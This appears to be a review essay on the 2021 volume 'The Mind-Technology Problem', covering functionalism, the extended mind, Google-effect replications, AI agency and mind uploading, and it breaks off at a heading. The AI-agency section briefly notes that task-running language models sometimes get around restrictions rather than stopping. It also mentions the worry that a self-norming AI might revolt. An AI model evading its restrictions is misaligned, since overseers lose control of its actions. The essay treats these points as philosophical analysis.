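# "The Mind-Technology Problem" (2021), edited by Robert Clowes, Klaus Gärtner and Inês Hipólito

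## The book and its claim to replace the mind-body problem

*The Mind-Technology Problem*, published by Springer in September 2021, collects thirteen philosophical chapters on what computers, phones and artificial intelligence (AI) mean for the study of the mind. Its editors are Robert Clowes and Klaus Gärtner, who work in Lisbon, and Inês Hipólito, then at the Humboldt University in Berlin. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers of mind have mostly asked how the mind relates to matter and acts on it. The puzzles around that question are known as the mind-body problem, which most historians trace to René Descartes. In their introduction, the editors claim that a different set of puzzles has now succeeded it, one that arises once people take minds to be mechanisms and machines do intelligent work. They call it the mind-technology problem.

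The book grew out of a conference, "Minds, Selves and 21st Century Technology", held in Lisbon in June 2016. The editors write that the volume would not have been possible without the philosopher Susan Schneider, who helped bring about the conference. The following summer, *Call for Papers The Mind-Technology Problem* (Hipolito, 2017) invited further chapters, preferably on technologies that already existed or nearly did, and named nine confirmed authors. Two of the nine, Richard Heersmink and Ron Chrisley, have no chapter in the finished book. The book has an introduction and three parts of four chapters each. The parts cover the metaphysics of mind, including whether AI can have agency or consciousness; mind uploading, the supposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer; and the idea that devices can be part of a mind.

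### The problem Descartes left

Descartes explained living bodies by comparing them with machines, but he exempted the human mind. In his view, now known as substance dualism, matter takes up space, while the mind is a different kind of thing that thinks and takes up none. This makes it hard to explain how the two affect each other, as they plainly do when a decision moves an arm.

In a letter of May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how something that only thinks could move a body. His answers did not satisfy her, and she eventually wrote that she found it easier to accept that the mind is material and extended than that an immaterial thing could move a body. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whom the editors cite, reads her remark as a very early form of an argument for materialism. The argument is that minds cause bodily movements, and it is hard to see how anything immaterial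 could, so minds are probably material.

Clowes and colleagues call the mind-body problem a "constellation" of questions. The central one is how mind and body interact, and others include how anyone can know that other people have minds and whether the will is free. The questions form this pattern only on the assumption that mind is a different sort of stuff from matter, and without that assumption they form another. The editors admit that scholars dispute whether there was ever a single mind-body problem, and that its contents have shifted over the years. The idea of a constellation can accommodate this, but it is then harder to say when one constellation has ended and another begun.

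### What the computer changed

The editors draw their account of how the assumption was lost from *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), by the MIT historian Bruce Mazlish. Mazlish started from Sigmund Freud's remark that science had dealt human self-regard three shocks. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud, by his own account, showed that people are not masters of their own minds. Mazlish added the computer as a fourth. The psychologist Jerome Bruner had pointed out in the 1950s that each shock also closes a gap. After Copernicus and Newton, the heavens obey the same laws as the Earth, and after Darwin, one process accounts for both humans and other animals. For Mazlish, the computer closes the gap between people and the machines they make, which differ only in degree, as Publishers Weekly summarised his view. Kirkus Reviews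 found Mazlish's book interesting but "finally, unconvincing". The editors concede that the idea is controversial but make it central to their problem.

People have often likened themselves to the latest technology, such as hydraulics in Descartes's day and the telegraph in the nineteenth century. The editors give two reasons for thinking that the computer is more than the latest example. Computing gives engineers mechanisms for trying to build something intelligent, and the resulting systems do work that once only human minds could do.

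The philosophical position that went with this change is functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. Pain, on this view, is whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. The definition does not mention neurons, so a computer, or a Martian with green slime for a brain, could be in pain if some state inside it had those causes and effects. The identity theory, functionalism's immediate predecessor, had equated mental states with brain states and so tied pain rather closely to creatures built like us. Functionalists often compared the mind to software, which can run on many kinds of hardware, though the editors note that one can state the view without mentioning computers.

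In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the claim that a computer running the right program would really have a mind, and "weak AI" to the more modest project of using computers as tools or as models of thinking. The editors caution that a machine could match people at every task and still fall short of strong AI in Searle's sense, because it might have no subjective experience. Philosophers call such experience phenomenal consciousness. It includes what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and a thermostat presumably has none of it.

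With this background in place, the editors can say what they think has been swapped for what. Under the mind-body problem, philosophers assumed they knew well enough what mental processes were and struggled to see how such processes could move matter. Under the mind-technology problem, they assume that mental processes are material and struggle to say what makes a process mental. The editors divide the new problem into four questions, of which the last is practical:

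1. Which mechanisms are distinctive of minds, and what, if anything, makes human minds special?
2. How do minds emerge from matter, and which kinds of mechanism account for their abilities?
3. What, if anything, separates the intelligent processes in natural minds from those in artefacts?
4. How are people to live with the apparently intelligent systems they create, and how can they shape what those systems become?

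They also describe two stages. In the first, which begins with Alan Turing's work on computation, the challenge is conceptual and confined to laboratories and seminar rooms. Their example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Few people had to change how they lived because of AlphaGo, but it took over a task that many had thought only humans could do. The second stage begins when such systems become part of daily life, as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa did, and people have to decide how far to rely on them. The editors are especially interested in small children who talk to these assistants. Children come to think of themselves as having beliefs and desires partly because the people around them treat them that way, so growing up among talking devices might change what they take a mind to be.

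### How much of the old problem is gone

The editors are right that interaction stops being a puzzle if the mind is material, but any materialist can say this. Elisabeth saw this solution in 1643, the French physician La Mettrie published *Man a Machine* about a century later, and the identity theorists of the twentieth century rejected immaterial minds without relying on computers. The editors maintain that science and technology, more than philosophical argument, made dualism hard to believe, but they mostly assert this rather than show it. It may well be true of the wider public, although the editors think that much dualism survives there.

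Functionalism makes a clearer difference to the question of what counts as a mind. If pain is a certain brain state, a computer can't have it. If pain is whatever plays a certain role, then computers, Martians and perhaps stranger things might all have it, and machines make it urgent to work out which of them do.

The dissolution of the mind-body problem looks least complete for consciousness. If a machine had a state that did everything pain does, it would still seem possible to ask whether the machine hurts. Some functionalists, including Daniel Dennett, reply that once every function has been explained, there is nothing left to explain. David Chalmers disagrees, and the editors, who say dualists are now scarce, name him as a notable exception. They do not try to settle the dispute, but they list consciousness among the problems that functionalism left unsolved and describe the functionalist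 resolution of the mind-body problem as "perhaps unstable".

I think this description is right, and it weakens the case for the word "successor". Most of what troubles people today about mind and body is how matter gives rise to experience, and the editors' own list includes this question, as how minds emerge from matter. Near the end of the introduction they put their claim more modestly, as "a new way of arranging familiar problems". That version is quite plausible.

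### Otto's notebook and the making of minds

Functionalism also makes it less clear where a mind stops. If what matters is the job a mind's parts do rather than what they are made of, their location may not matter either. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), the main source Clowes and colleagues rely on here, argued that objects outside the body can be part of what realises a person's mind. This claim is now known as the extended mind thesis.

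Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. So players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers say that if this happened in the head, everyone would call it thinking, and that the fact that it happens outside the skull is no good reason to call it anything else.

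Their best-known case concerns belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry is reliably available to him and guides what he does, as memory does for Inga. If the entry were 51st Street, he would go to 51st Street, even if nothing inside his body were different.

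In the philosopher Brie Gertler's reconstruction, the argument starts from the premise that the notebook's records play the same causal and explanatory role as ordinary beliefs. Anyone who rejects functionalism about belief need not accept the rest of the argument. Clark and Chalmers also do not extend it to everything mental. They allow that experiences, which functionalism had trouble explaining, may depend only on what happens inside a person.

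The editors place Otto in a longer history, arguing that human beings have always remade their own minds by making tools. They cite the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who connects the development of the stone axe with a growing ability to combine different kinds of thought, and research that links Bronze Age counting tokens to mathematical ability. They contrast this view with a strong form of evolutionary psychology, which holds that people still have brains adapted to the African savannah and merely live in unfamiliar surroundings. The evidence is uneven. Neuroscientists have compared the brains of people who can and cannot read, but nobody can examine the minds of early axe makers, so claims about how stone axes changed thought are conjectures.

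The editors do not always distinguish the claim that using tools changes how people think from the claim that tools are literally parts of minds. Evidence for the first gives little support to the second. Learning to read, for example, could alter a brain a great deal without making any book part of its reader's mind.

### Floridi's objection

The philosopher Luciano Floridi disputes both. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) he too counts a fourth shock after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. He agrees that information technology has transformed people's surroundings and led them to see themselves as "inforgs", organisms that process information among other things that process information. But he thinks their cognitive abilities have stayed more or less the same. He also doesn't think machines have become intelligent, because computers manipulate symbols without understanding what the symbols mean.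 In his view, IBM's Watson showed only that an artefact can be smart without being intelligent when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He calls the idea of the extended mind outdated because it still assumes a solitary Cartesian agent in control of its notebooks and phones.

Clowes and colleagues reply that this last charge gets the theory wrong, because defenders of the extended mind spread agency across the person and the equipment rather than positing a commander who stands apart from the equipment. That is a fair reading of Clark and Chalmers, who describe person and object as one coupled system whose parts jointly govern behaviour. The editors also accept Floridi's history and use it against him. He treats writing as the first great information technology, and they see no reason why digital technology should leave cognition unchanged if learning to read reshaped it.

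It is a good question, but the editors cannot answer it by analogy. Looking something up on a phone takes a few seconds, without the years of childhood practice that reading requires. The editors need evidence about present-day devices, and they rely on the example of memory.

### The Google effect

The evidence comes from *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), which reported four experiments. In one, participants answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to show whether each word they saw was red or blue while holding a six-digit number in mind. People tend to respond more slowly when a word is already on their mind, because it distracts them from the colour. After hard questions, participants took 712 milliseconds on average for computer words such as "Google" and 591 for general words. After easy questions, the averages were 603 and 559.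 Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people think of the computer when they meet a gap in their knowledge.

Other experiments in the series tested memory more directly. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer and, according to a feature in Nature, seemed to remember them less well if they had been told that the computer would save them. They often remembered the folder where the statements were saved instead. The editors draw on this finding when they say that some people may remember how to reach information rather than the information itself.

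A team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, including the colour-naming experiment, for which it found no significant effect with 234 participants. Eight of the 21 replications found no significant effect, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), and the effects overall were about half as large as the originals. Sparrow objected that the team had repeated words, had asked for the six-digit number once per block instead of after every word, as in the original, and had used computer terms that were obsolete by then (the original experiment, from 2006, used terms such as Altavista and Netscape).

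Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, tried again, addressing the original author's objections. The new version used up-to-date German words, showed each only once, and tested memory for a number after every word. After hard questions, the 89 participants in the final analysis were no slower on internet words (821 milliseconds) than on the rest (825). The data were about five times more likely if the predicted effect was absent than if it was present. The participants were a convenience sample of students, friends and relatives, and the age limit of 44 departed from the registered plan. Even so, two attempts to find the effect have now failed. The book appeared after both, but the editors mention neither in their introduction.

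The saving result has done better, although researchers at a meeting of the Association for Psychological Science had reported repeated failures to find it, according to The Hechinger Report. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, later found the effect in participants whose practice session had shown that the computer saved files reliably, but not in those whose practice had shown it to be unreliable. A second experiment found the effect across ten topics of trivia. The paper came out in October 2021, a month after the book. It fits the extended mind rather well, since Clark and Chalmers also required that a notebook be dependable before it could count as part of anyone's memory.

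In *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate effect on average. This average is hard to interpret because individual results ran from −0.85 to 4.38, on a scale where 0.8 counts as large, and the studies measured things as different as recall, brain activity and people's confidence in their own intelligence.

There is decent evidence that people make less effort to remember what they trust a machine to store. Floridi could accept that and concede little, because a person who stops memorising addresses may be able to start again. It is also unclear whether the internet has much to do with the effect. When the 2011 study appeared, the British Psychological Society pointed out that it had not involved the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same result. That would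 fit the editors' long history of tools and minds, but it would count against the idea that smart devices have begun a new stage in it.

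## Whether AI can have agency or consciousness

One of the editors' four questions was what, if anything, separates the intelligent processes in natural minds from those in artefacts. The first part of the book has four chapters on this question. One is about whether AI systems are agents, meaning roughly that they can act intentionally, and the other three are about what it would take for a machine to think or have experiences.

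### Four conditions for being an agent

Whether something is an agent affects how people treat it. Adults do not hold a two-year-old accountable, for example, because they do not regard the child as an agent. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Agency?*, Swanepoel (2021) looks for a test of agency that would also work for machines. The standard view defines an agent as something that acts intentionally, but to be useful this definition needs an account of what makes an action intentional. Swanepoel therefore looks for what four philosophers' accounts of human agency have in common.

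Harry Frankfurt's account is based on desires about desires. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want not to want it. If she drinks anyway, her will is not free. Michael Bratman emphasises plans. On his account, an agent sees herself as having a past and a future and works out the steps to her goals, even if the goal is only a cup of tea. Christine Korsgaard thinks that people make themselves into agents by acting. Since that is what actions are for, an incoherent action is defective in much the same way as a house that gives no shelter. David Velleman thinks that agents have a basic drive to make sense of what they are doing, and tend to choose whatever they would find most intelligible.

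Swanepoel finds four shared features and calls them common-ground agency. People need to reflect to sort out their desires or follow norms. They need a sense of time to plan or to overcome an addiction. They need to be aware of their surroundings because most desires and plans concern things outside themselves. They also need freedom of choice, since otherwise they would only simulate obeying norms.

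The last of these needs the most explanation. Suppose two people stop at a red light, but one of them is chained to a post. According to Swanepoel, only the other is really obeying the rule, because nobody can obey a rule they cannot break. Korsgaard held a similar view. Frankfurt is a less likely ally, as he is best known for arguing that people can be morally responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. Responsibility is not quite the same as agency, but his point seems to carry over, since a pedestrian who stops because the light is red, without noticing the chain, does appear to be obeying the rule.

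Since these conditions describe human beings, Swanepoel also gives an "AI-friendly" version of each, which avoids words such as "awareness" and "desire".

| Condition | AI-friendly version | Verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection and deliberation | The system has goals, belief networks and preferences, ranks its goals, and computes that all these affect what it does | Met, on the most liberal reading |
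| Awareness of self in time | The system computes its own presence in the past, present and future | Barely met |
| Critical awareness of the environment | The system takes in its surroundings, weighs its options and computes the effects of its actions | Met, on the most generous reading |
| Freedom of choice | The system can deliberately break the rules | Not met |

Swanepoel's verdicts on whether AI meets the four conditions for agency are mixed, although the opening claim that AI "fails to satisfy the four features" sounds as though it met none. An agent has to meet all four, so one clear failure is enough to rule AI out.

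The favourable verdicts rest on fairly simple systems. Programmers had long written software with "beliefs" and "desires", where a belief might be just the value of a variable, and in 2005 researchers reported a robot that could tell its own mirror image from an identical robot. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a room, detects dirt and returns to its dock when it has finished. The verdict on time is harder to follow. Swanepoel grants that computers keep records and can calculate what to do next, but objects that the future does not matter to them. That may well be true, but the AI-friendly version required only that a system could compute its presence at a future time, so the objection brings back a requirement that this version was supposed to drop.

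Swanepoel argues that AI fails the freedom condition because a machine cannot act against its programming. She also suggests a deeper reason, that AI may not be an agent because it feels nothing. Agents identify with their desires and have a sense of themselves, and this may require phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. People learn to ride a bicycle from the feeling of toppling over, without calculating any angles. A lack of feeling might explain why AI falls short, but it is not further evidence that it does, and Swanepoel has already explained the one clear failure by programming.

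### What language models change

Swanepoel says the analysis mainly concerns rule-based AI, because most systems in daily use worked that way, and might not hold in 50 years. ChatGPT appeared fourteen months after the book, and language models now plan and carry out long tasks.

By itself, a language model only continues a text. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how engineers turn one into an agent of sorts. They give it a memory outside the model, have it write a plan and check its work, and connect it to tools such as web browsers or to other models. The resulting system can rank its goals, keep track of what it has done and what remains, and read the results of its actions. It meets the AI-friendly versions of reflection, awareness of time and awareness of the environment without needing a very generous reading. But it is still just as doubtful that its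 future matters to it.

Swanepoel's conclusion about freedom may be right, but the argument for it fails. Developers train a language model on examples and feedback rather than writing its rules of conduct into code line by line, and it sometimes does what they trained it not to do. The model still cannot depart from what its network computes, but people cannot depart from what their brains do either, so this limit would count equally against human freedom.

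Language models that carry out tasks sometimes get around a restriction instead of stopping. This is deliberate rule-breaking in Swanepoel's sense only if the model knows that the rule applies and chooses to violate it. The model might instead treat the restriction as one more technical obstacle, much as a robot vacuum steers around a chair put there to keep it out of a corner. Evidence of deliberate violation would have to show that the model recognised the restriction as a rule and that this recognition could have stopped it.

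In a 2025 journal paper, Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are agents, but for different reasons. They think an agent must produce and maintain itself, derive its norms from its own need to keep going, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar does all of this. A language model depends on people to build it and keep it running, and its goals come from its training and its users. It comes somewhat closer to being the source of its own behaviour, because it feeds its output back into itself, and memory and tools extend this. Barandiaran and Almendros call such models "interlocutor automata". They add that the lack of real agency may be a safety feature, since a system that made its own norms might revolt.

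One of their supporting claims is that a model never detects its mistake unless someone prompts it. This is hard to reconcile with the self-checking they describe elsewhere, but their main argument does not depend on the claim.

The two negative answers differ on whether agency begins with life or with deliberation. Barandiaran and Almendros count a bacterium as an agent, but it would fail Swanepoel's test because it cannot reflect on its desires. A language model with memory and tools does fairly well on Swanepoel's easier conditions and badly on those of Barandiaran and Almendros. They accept, however, that anyone who defines the mind by information processing could comfortably call language models agents.

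In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask the narrower question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They find strong evidence for one ingredient of these, internal representations of the world. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Using a separate program, the researchers could then determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or no piece, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model did equally well in games whose opening move was missing from its training data.

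Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about the other ingredient, stable dispositions to act, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Perhaps each conversation is a separate agent, and the one playing chess has no goals involving poetry. Or perhaps they all share an underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) still considered the data inconclusive when the paper appeared in a journal in July 2026. The behavioural evidence in the earlier version came largely from GPT-3 and GPT-4 playing economic games. A model that pursues one goal through a long task is better evidence of stability, though only within that task.

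### Bickhard on minds and self-maintenance

Bickhard (2021), in *Emergent Mental Phenomena*, uses the same bacterium to argue more broadly that minds could emerge in artefacts, but not in present-day computers. A mind emerges if it arises from the organisation of simpler things that have no minds. Jaegwon Kim argued that a new arrangement of particles has no causal powers beyond those of the particles, so an emergent mind would have no effects of its own. Bickhard replies that this assumes a world of particles. If the world consists of processes, as he takes quantum field theory to show, then the way a process is organised always affects what it does, and a new organisation can have new effects.

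Bickhard then has to explain how anything can go well or badly in a world of physical processes. An atom lasts indefinitely if nothing disturbs it. A candle flame lasts only while it has wax and oxygen, and it helps to supply them, because its heat melts the wax and sets up a current that draws in air. A bacterium can also adjust what it does. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, and otherwise tumbles in a new direction. Some events help such systems persist and others harm them, and Bickhard bases the difference between functioning and malfunctioning on this.

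Bickhard explains representation with the same idea. A frog ready to flick its tongue and eat anticipates a result, and if the thing in front of it is a pebble, the anticipation is false. He holds that a constantly updated web of such anticipations amounts to a basic kind of consciousness. Reflective consciousness needs a further level of the nervous system, which interacts with the first level as the first level interacts with the world.

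Ordinary computers do not have to maintain themselves to keep existing. A robot vacuum may return to its dock to recharge, but it is still a vacuum cleaner when its battery is flat, whereas a bacterium that can no longer maintain itself soon falls apart. An artificial mind would therefore have to be something like artificial life, which Bickhard calls "a major challenge".

Bickhard's account explains well why mistakes matter to living things, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that nothing else can represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein point to training as another possible source of function. Training preserves the network settings that reduce errors, much as natural selection preserves useful traits, and this might give the network's internal states the function of representing something. Bickhard needs to explain why only self-maintenance can provide that function.

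Bickhard's account of experience has a similar gap. He observes that the best-known arguments against physical explanations of consciousness assume that the same physical process could have occurred with different experiences, or with none. Perhaps the process could not have occurred without the experience it has, just as an arc could not be the arc of a particular circle without its relation to that circle's centre. This would block the arguments, but he does not show that experience is like this.

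### Frankish's virtual mind

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and some assign the two to separate systems in the brain. In *Technology and the Human Minds*, Frankish (2021) asks what could drive the slow system and why evolution would have produced a general-purpose reasoning device. He concludes that there is no such device and that deliberate thinking is something people do using their automatic processes.

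Someone doing long division on paper breaks the problem into steps so small that the answer to each just comes to mind. Each written answer prompts the next step. Talking to oneself works in much the same way. Adults talk children through problems, and the children later talk themselves through them, first aloud and then in their heads. Frankish calls the result a virtual mind because it runs on the biological brain in roughly the way an operating system runs on a computer.

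If Frankish is right, the virtual mind is much easier to enhance than the automatic processes. It takes only a new technique or tool, whereas improving the automatic processes would mean interfering with the brain, perhaps with drugs, implants or genetic changes. A calculator, for example, turns hard arithmetic into the easy problem of which keys to press. Frankish counts the work of the person and the calculator as one extended process of thought, which is close to what Clark and Chalmers said about Otto and his notebook.

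Frankish thought the order of construction mattered for AI. He compared programming general reasoning directly to writing an operating system with no machine to run it on. He allowed that it might be possible in principle, perhaps even in computational terms, which Bickhard would deny. But he thought it more feasible to build artificial creatures with animal-like abilities and then teach them to reason through a long childhood. Partly for this reason, he considered it alarmist to worry that AI would take control of its own development.

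Developers skipped the animal stage with language models and trained them on text, which includes a vast record of people's deliberate reasoning. Yet the newer models reason in a way that looks much like Frankish's mechanism. A model writes out an intermediate step, which becomes part of the input for the next. His account of deliberate thought has therefore held up better than his forecast, and we can no longer draw the reassurance he drew from a slow childhood. It is still unclear whether a model does what people do when they think. Frankish defines deliberate thought as involving intentional actions, which respond to beliefs and desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein could not establish that language models have beliefs and desires.

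Frankish was more worried about AI that serves people, which could make them less independent whether or not it is an agent. A lawyer who bought an earpiece that supplies relevant cases on demand, instead of spending years studying them, would be poorly placed to judge what it supplied. Whoever controlled the device could influence the lawyer's thinking. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a similar loss of independence among writers whose software suggests the next words and who may come to regard the suggestions as their own.

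### Intel-Mary and the origin of experience

Vision (2021), in *Consciousness*, imagines Mary, a patient whose nervous system is failing. Doctors slowly replace her neurons with chips of the same size, until perhaps 51% of her nerve cells are artificial. Throughout, she behaves much as before and says that she is thirsty or has a headache. It would be odd to disbelieve her after an early replacement, and it is hard to say when doubt should begin.

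Vision does not think this settles whether Intel-Mary, as he calls her, is conscious. Her behaviour might not stay the same in reality, and even if it did, she might be deluded about how her experience compares with before. The material could matter too. Carbon forms stable double bonds more easily than silicon, although it is only speculation that this affects consciousness.

We couldn't conclude much about language models from a favourable verdict anyway. Someone could believe Intel-Mary and still doubt a chatbot, because Mary's chips take over the work of her own neurons, while a language model has learned to talk about headaches from what people have written.

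Most of the chapter concerns where experience comes from. Emergentists think it arose only once matter had developed in the right way. Panpsychists think the basic constituents of matter had some form of it from the start. They point out that physicists describe only what matter does, such as how strongly charges attract or repel each other, and suggest that its inner nature is conscious. Vision objects that nobody knows how countless tiny experiences could combine into one person's experience. For example, ten people's pains do not add up to a larger pain that an eleventh person feels.

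David Chalmers has proposed a milder version, in which the basic constituents are not conscious but have properties that entail consciousness. Vision replies that such entailments are too easy to produce. If we describe hydrogen partly as something that forms water with oxygen, we can deduce facts about water from the description, but only because we included them in it.

Panpsychists complain that emergentists must accept a brute link between matter and experience, one with no further explanation. Vision answers that brute links are more familiar than they seem. He argues that nothing further explains why gold is the element with atomic number 79, and that colours depend on things that have no colour. These examples do not help him much. Gold's atomic structure explains how gold behaves, which leaves little to puzzle over. Colour seems brute largely because of how it looks to us, and that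 is an instance of the link in dispute. Vision's objections to panpsychism are stronger than his defence of emergence, which he admits he has examined less closely.

Vision concludes that AI does not help settle the dispute between materialists and dualists, because the same question arises for silicon systems as for carbon-based ones. He seems to be right, which is a further reason to doubt that the mind-body problem has a successor.

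The authors also disagree with one another. Swanepoel suggests that AI is not an agent because it lacks phenomenal consciousness, but Frankish believes that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion, in which case its absence cannot be the reason. Vision finds it wildly implausible that people could be so mistaken about their own experience. Bickhard agrees with Vision that consciousness emerged, but hopes to explain the link between consciousness and what it emerged from, which Vision is willing to accept as a brute fact. Bickhard would also expect a computer program to have no experience, however well it talked. Intel-Mary is a harder case for him, because her chips only compute, but her body is alive and still has to keep itself going.

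## Whether a person could survive being uploaded

If functionalism is right, a computer that did everything a dying person's brain had done might have that person's mind. Companies already offer to freeze customers' brains in the hope that someone will one day upload them. The second part of the book has four chapters on whether this could work. Two conclude that it could not, one argues that gradual uploading is still an open possibility, and one describes how engineers might attempt it.

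### Piccinini's three obstacles

In *The Myth of Mind Uploading*, Piccinini (2021) points out that "uploading" is a misleading word. Software is easy to upload because it is a pattern of digits that any suitable computer can store, but almost nobody thinks a mind is software in this literal sense. The usual view is that the mind is the way the brain's networks are organised to process information. Engineers might reproduce this organisation by simulating one person's brain in detail, or surgeons might gradually replace the brain with artificial parts. Either way, the result would have to match how that person thinks and feels, and keep changing with experience as the person would have.

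The closest thing to a method for simulating a brain is to freeze it, slice it thinly, record every neuron and connection, and run mathematical models of neurons wired in the same way. Piccinini gives eight reasons why this would not reproduce an individual. The most persuasive is that wiring does not determine activity. Eve Marder and colleagues studied a cluster of 30 neurons that controls the stomach in crustaceans. The wiring is the same from animal to animal, but the activity varies, and one circuit can do different jobs depending on the chemicals that act on it. Freezing a brain destroys this kind of information. Scanning errors are another problem, since even a 99.99% accurate scan would get ten million of 100 billion neurons wrong.

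Another of the eight reasons is weaker. Tiny differences in a brain's starting state grow quickly, so even a nearly perfect simulation would soon diverge from the original. But drinking one more cup of coffee would also have changed what the original brain went on to do, without making its owner somebody else. A simulation only has to stay within the range of what the person might have thought and done, and Piccinini does not estimate how much error this allows.

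Recent work on flies gives some support to each side. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems presented a simulation of 139,255 neurons, wired as in a real fruit fly's brain and connected to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, although each neuron is only a simple model that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Wiring seems to account for more of a fly's behaviour than one might expect from Marder's work on crustaceans. But any healthy fly walks and grooms, so this does not show that the simulation captured anything peculiar to one fly. The simulation also cannot form memories, because its activity does not change its connections.

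A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and scientists cannot study it as freely. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats recording a brain's activity as a separate task from mapping its structure. Recordings of human brain activity are still far too coarse. Researchers cannot yet observe a living brain in enough detail to copy it, according to Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026), a Russian article on digital copies of the brain. A new Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain plans to spend five years collecting data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Piccinini was right about the state of the science, but his prediction that uploading will probably remain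 unfeasible forever is much harder to assess.

He thinks replacement is no more practical. Replacing one neuron a second would take more than 3,000 years, and the surgery would damage the remaining tissue. He argues that replacing several neurons in one operation would only make the operation longer. This assumes that neurons have to be replaced one at a time, which might not be true of a technique that worked throughout the brain at once.

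Even if engineers solved all these problems, the copy might still have no experiences, because nobody knows what consciousness physically consists in. Computation does not depend on any particular material, much as the same message can travel as sound, radio waves or ink. But some functions require a physical effect on something. People can build blenders in many ways, for example, but a blender has to do something physical to food, which a simulated blender cannot do. Digital brain parts could produce consciousness if it is like computation, but not if it is more like blending, in which case we do not know what would produce it.

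Piccinini observes that many philosophers don't distinguish between these two possibilities. Blending is defined by what it does, and functionalism could likewise be true of consciousness even if no computation were enough for it. This useful point applies to Intel-Mary, whose doctors replaced her neurons with chips. Piccinini tentatively concludes that a digital upload would probably not be conscious. But his main reason is that he knows of no good argument that consciousness is computation, and he offers no argument that it isn't.

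Piccinini's remaining obstacle is that being copied is different from surviving. His principle of Survival Solitude says that a mind survives a process only if the process can leave at most one survivor. A photocopier that shredded each original would still produce only copies, because it could have produced ten, with no more reason to count one as the original than any other. Simulations could be multiplied in the same way, whereas gradual replacement leaves only one patient after each operation. Piccinini therefore thinks gradual replacement is the only route a person might survive, if it were feasible and preserved consciousness.

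The principle is plausible, but it makes survival depend on things that never happen. If engineers made one simulation and then destroyed their equipment, it would be odd for the patient's survival to depend on copies they never made. Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters, as long as someone afterwards continues the person's mental life in the right way. Piccinini mentions this view but does not try to refute it.

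### Fernando and the brain chips

Schneider and Corabi (2021), in *Cyborg Divas and Hybrid Minds*, also deny that people could survive uploading, mainly because of how a person would have to move through space. In their example, a machine in Siena scans and destroys Fernando's brain, and a computer in Washington almost instantly rebuilds its organisation. Only an abstract description of Fernando travels between the two cities. If he survived, he would have disappeared from one place and reappeared in another without passing through anywhere in between, which large objects do not normally do.

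David Chalmers suggested Yale University as a counterexample, because it once moved between Connecticut towns without travelling continuously along the road. Schneider and Corabi reply that a university exists by convention, so social practice can decide what counts as the same one, whereas a human being is a natural object. That seems a fair answer, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a person is a pattern of memories and character. Schneider and Corabi respond to this view that copying memories may not preserve even the pattern. Remembering a child's birthday party may require a mental state that the party caused in a sufficiently direct way, and a state reconstructed from a scan is caused less directly.

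Schneider and Corabi are more hopeful about using technology to improve minds. Andy Clark imagined a woman, Diva, who loses the ability to do division through brain damage and regains it when surgeons give her a chip. Schneider and Corabi agree with him that the chip is part of her thinking, and they suggest that working implants could confirm the extended mind thesis. Their main real-world example is an artificial hippocampus, a device meant to restore the ability to form new memories. They say it is in phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually come before approval, but Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, describes it only as "now being tested on humans".

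They also propose a test for whether consciousness can extend beyond biological tissue. Surgeons would put a chip in a part of the brain responsible for consciousness. If the patient remained conscious as before, consciousness could extend to artificial parts. If chips made of various materials kept failing there but worked elsewhere, that would suggest it could not.

Failed implants would probably be more informative than successful ones, because a chip that did everything the old tissue did would lead the patient to say that everything felt normal, whether or not it did. An implant also differs from Otto's notebook. Schneider and Corabi point out that a device could sit outside the body and communicate with the brain wirelessly, which would make it part of a mind that extends beyond the skull. But it would still have the rich connections to the brain that a notebook lacks.

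Even a successful implant might not preserve the person. For all anyone knows, they say, adding a single chip could end one person's existence and begin another's.

### Slow continuous uploading

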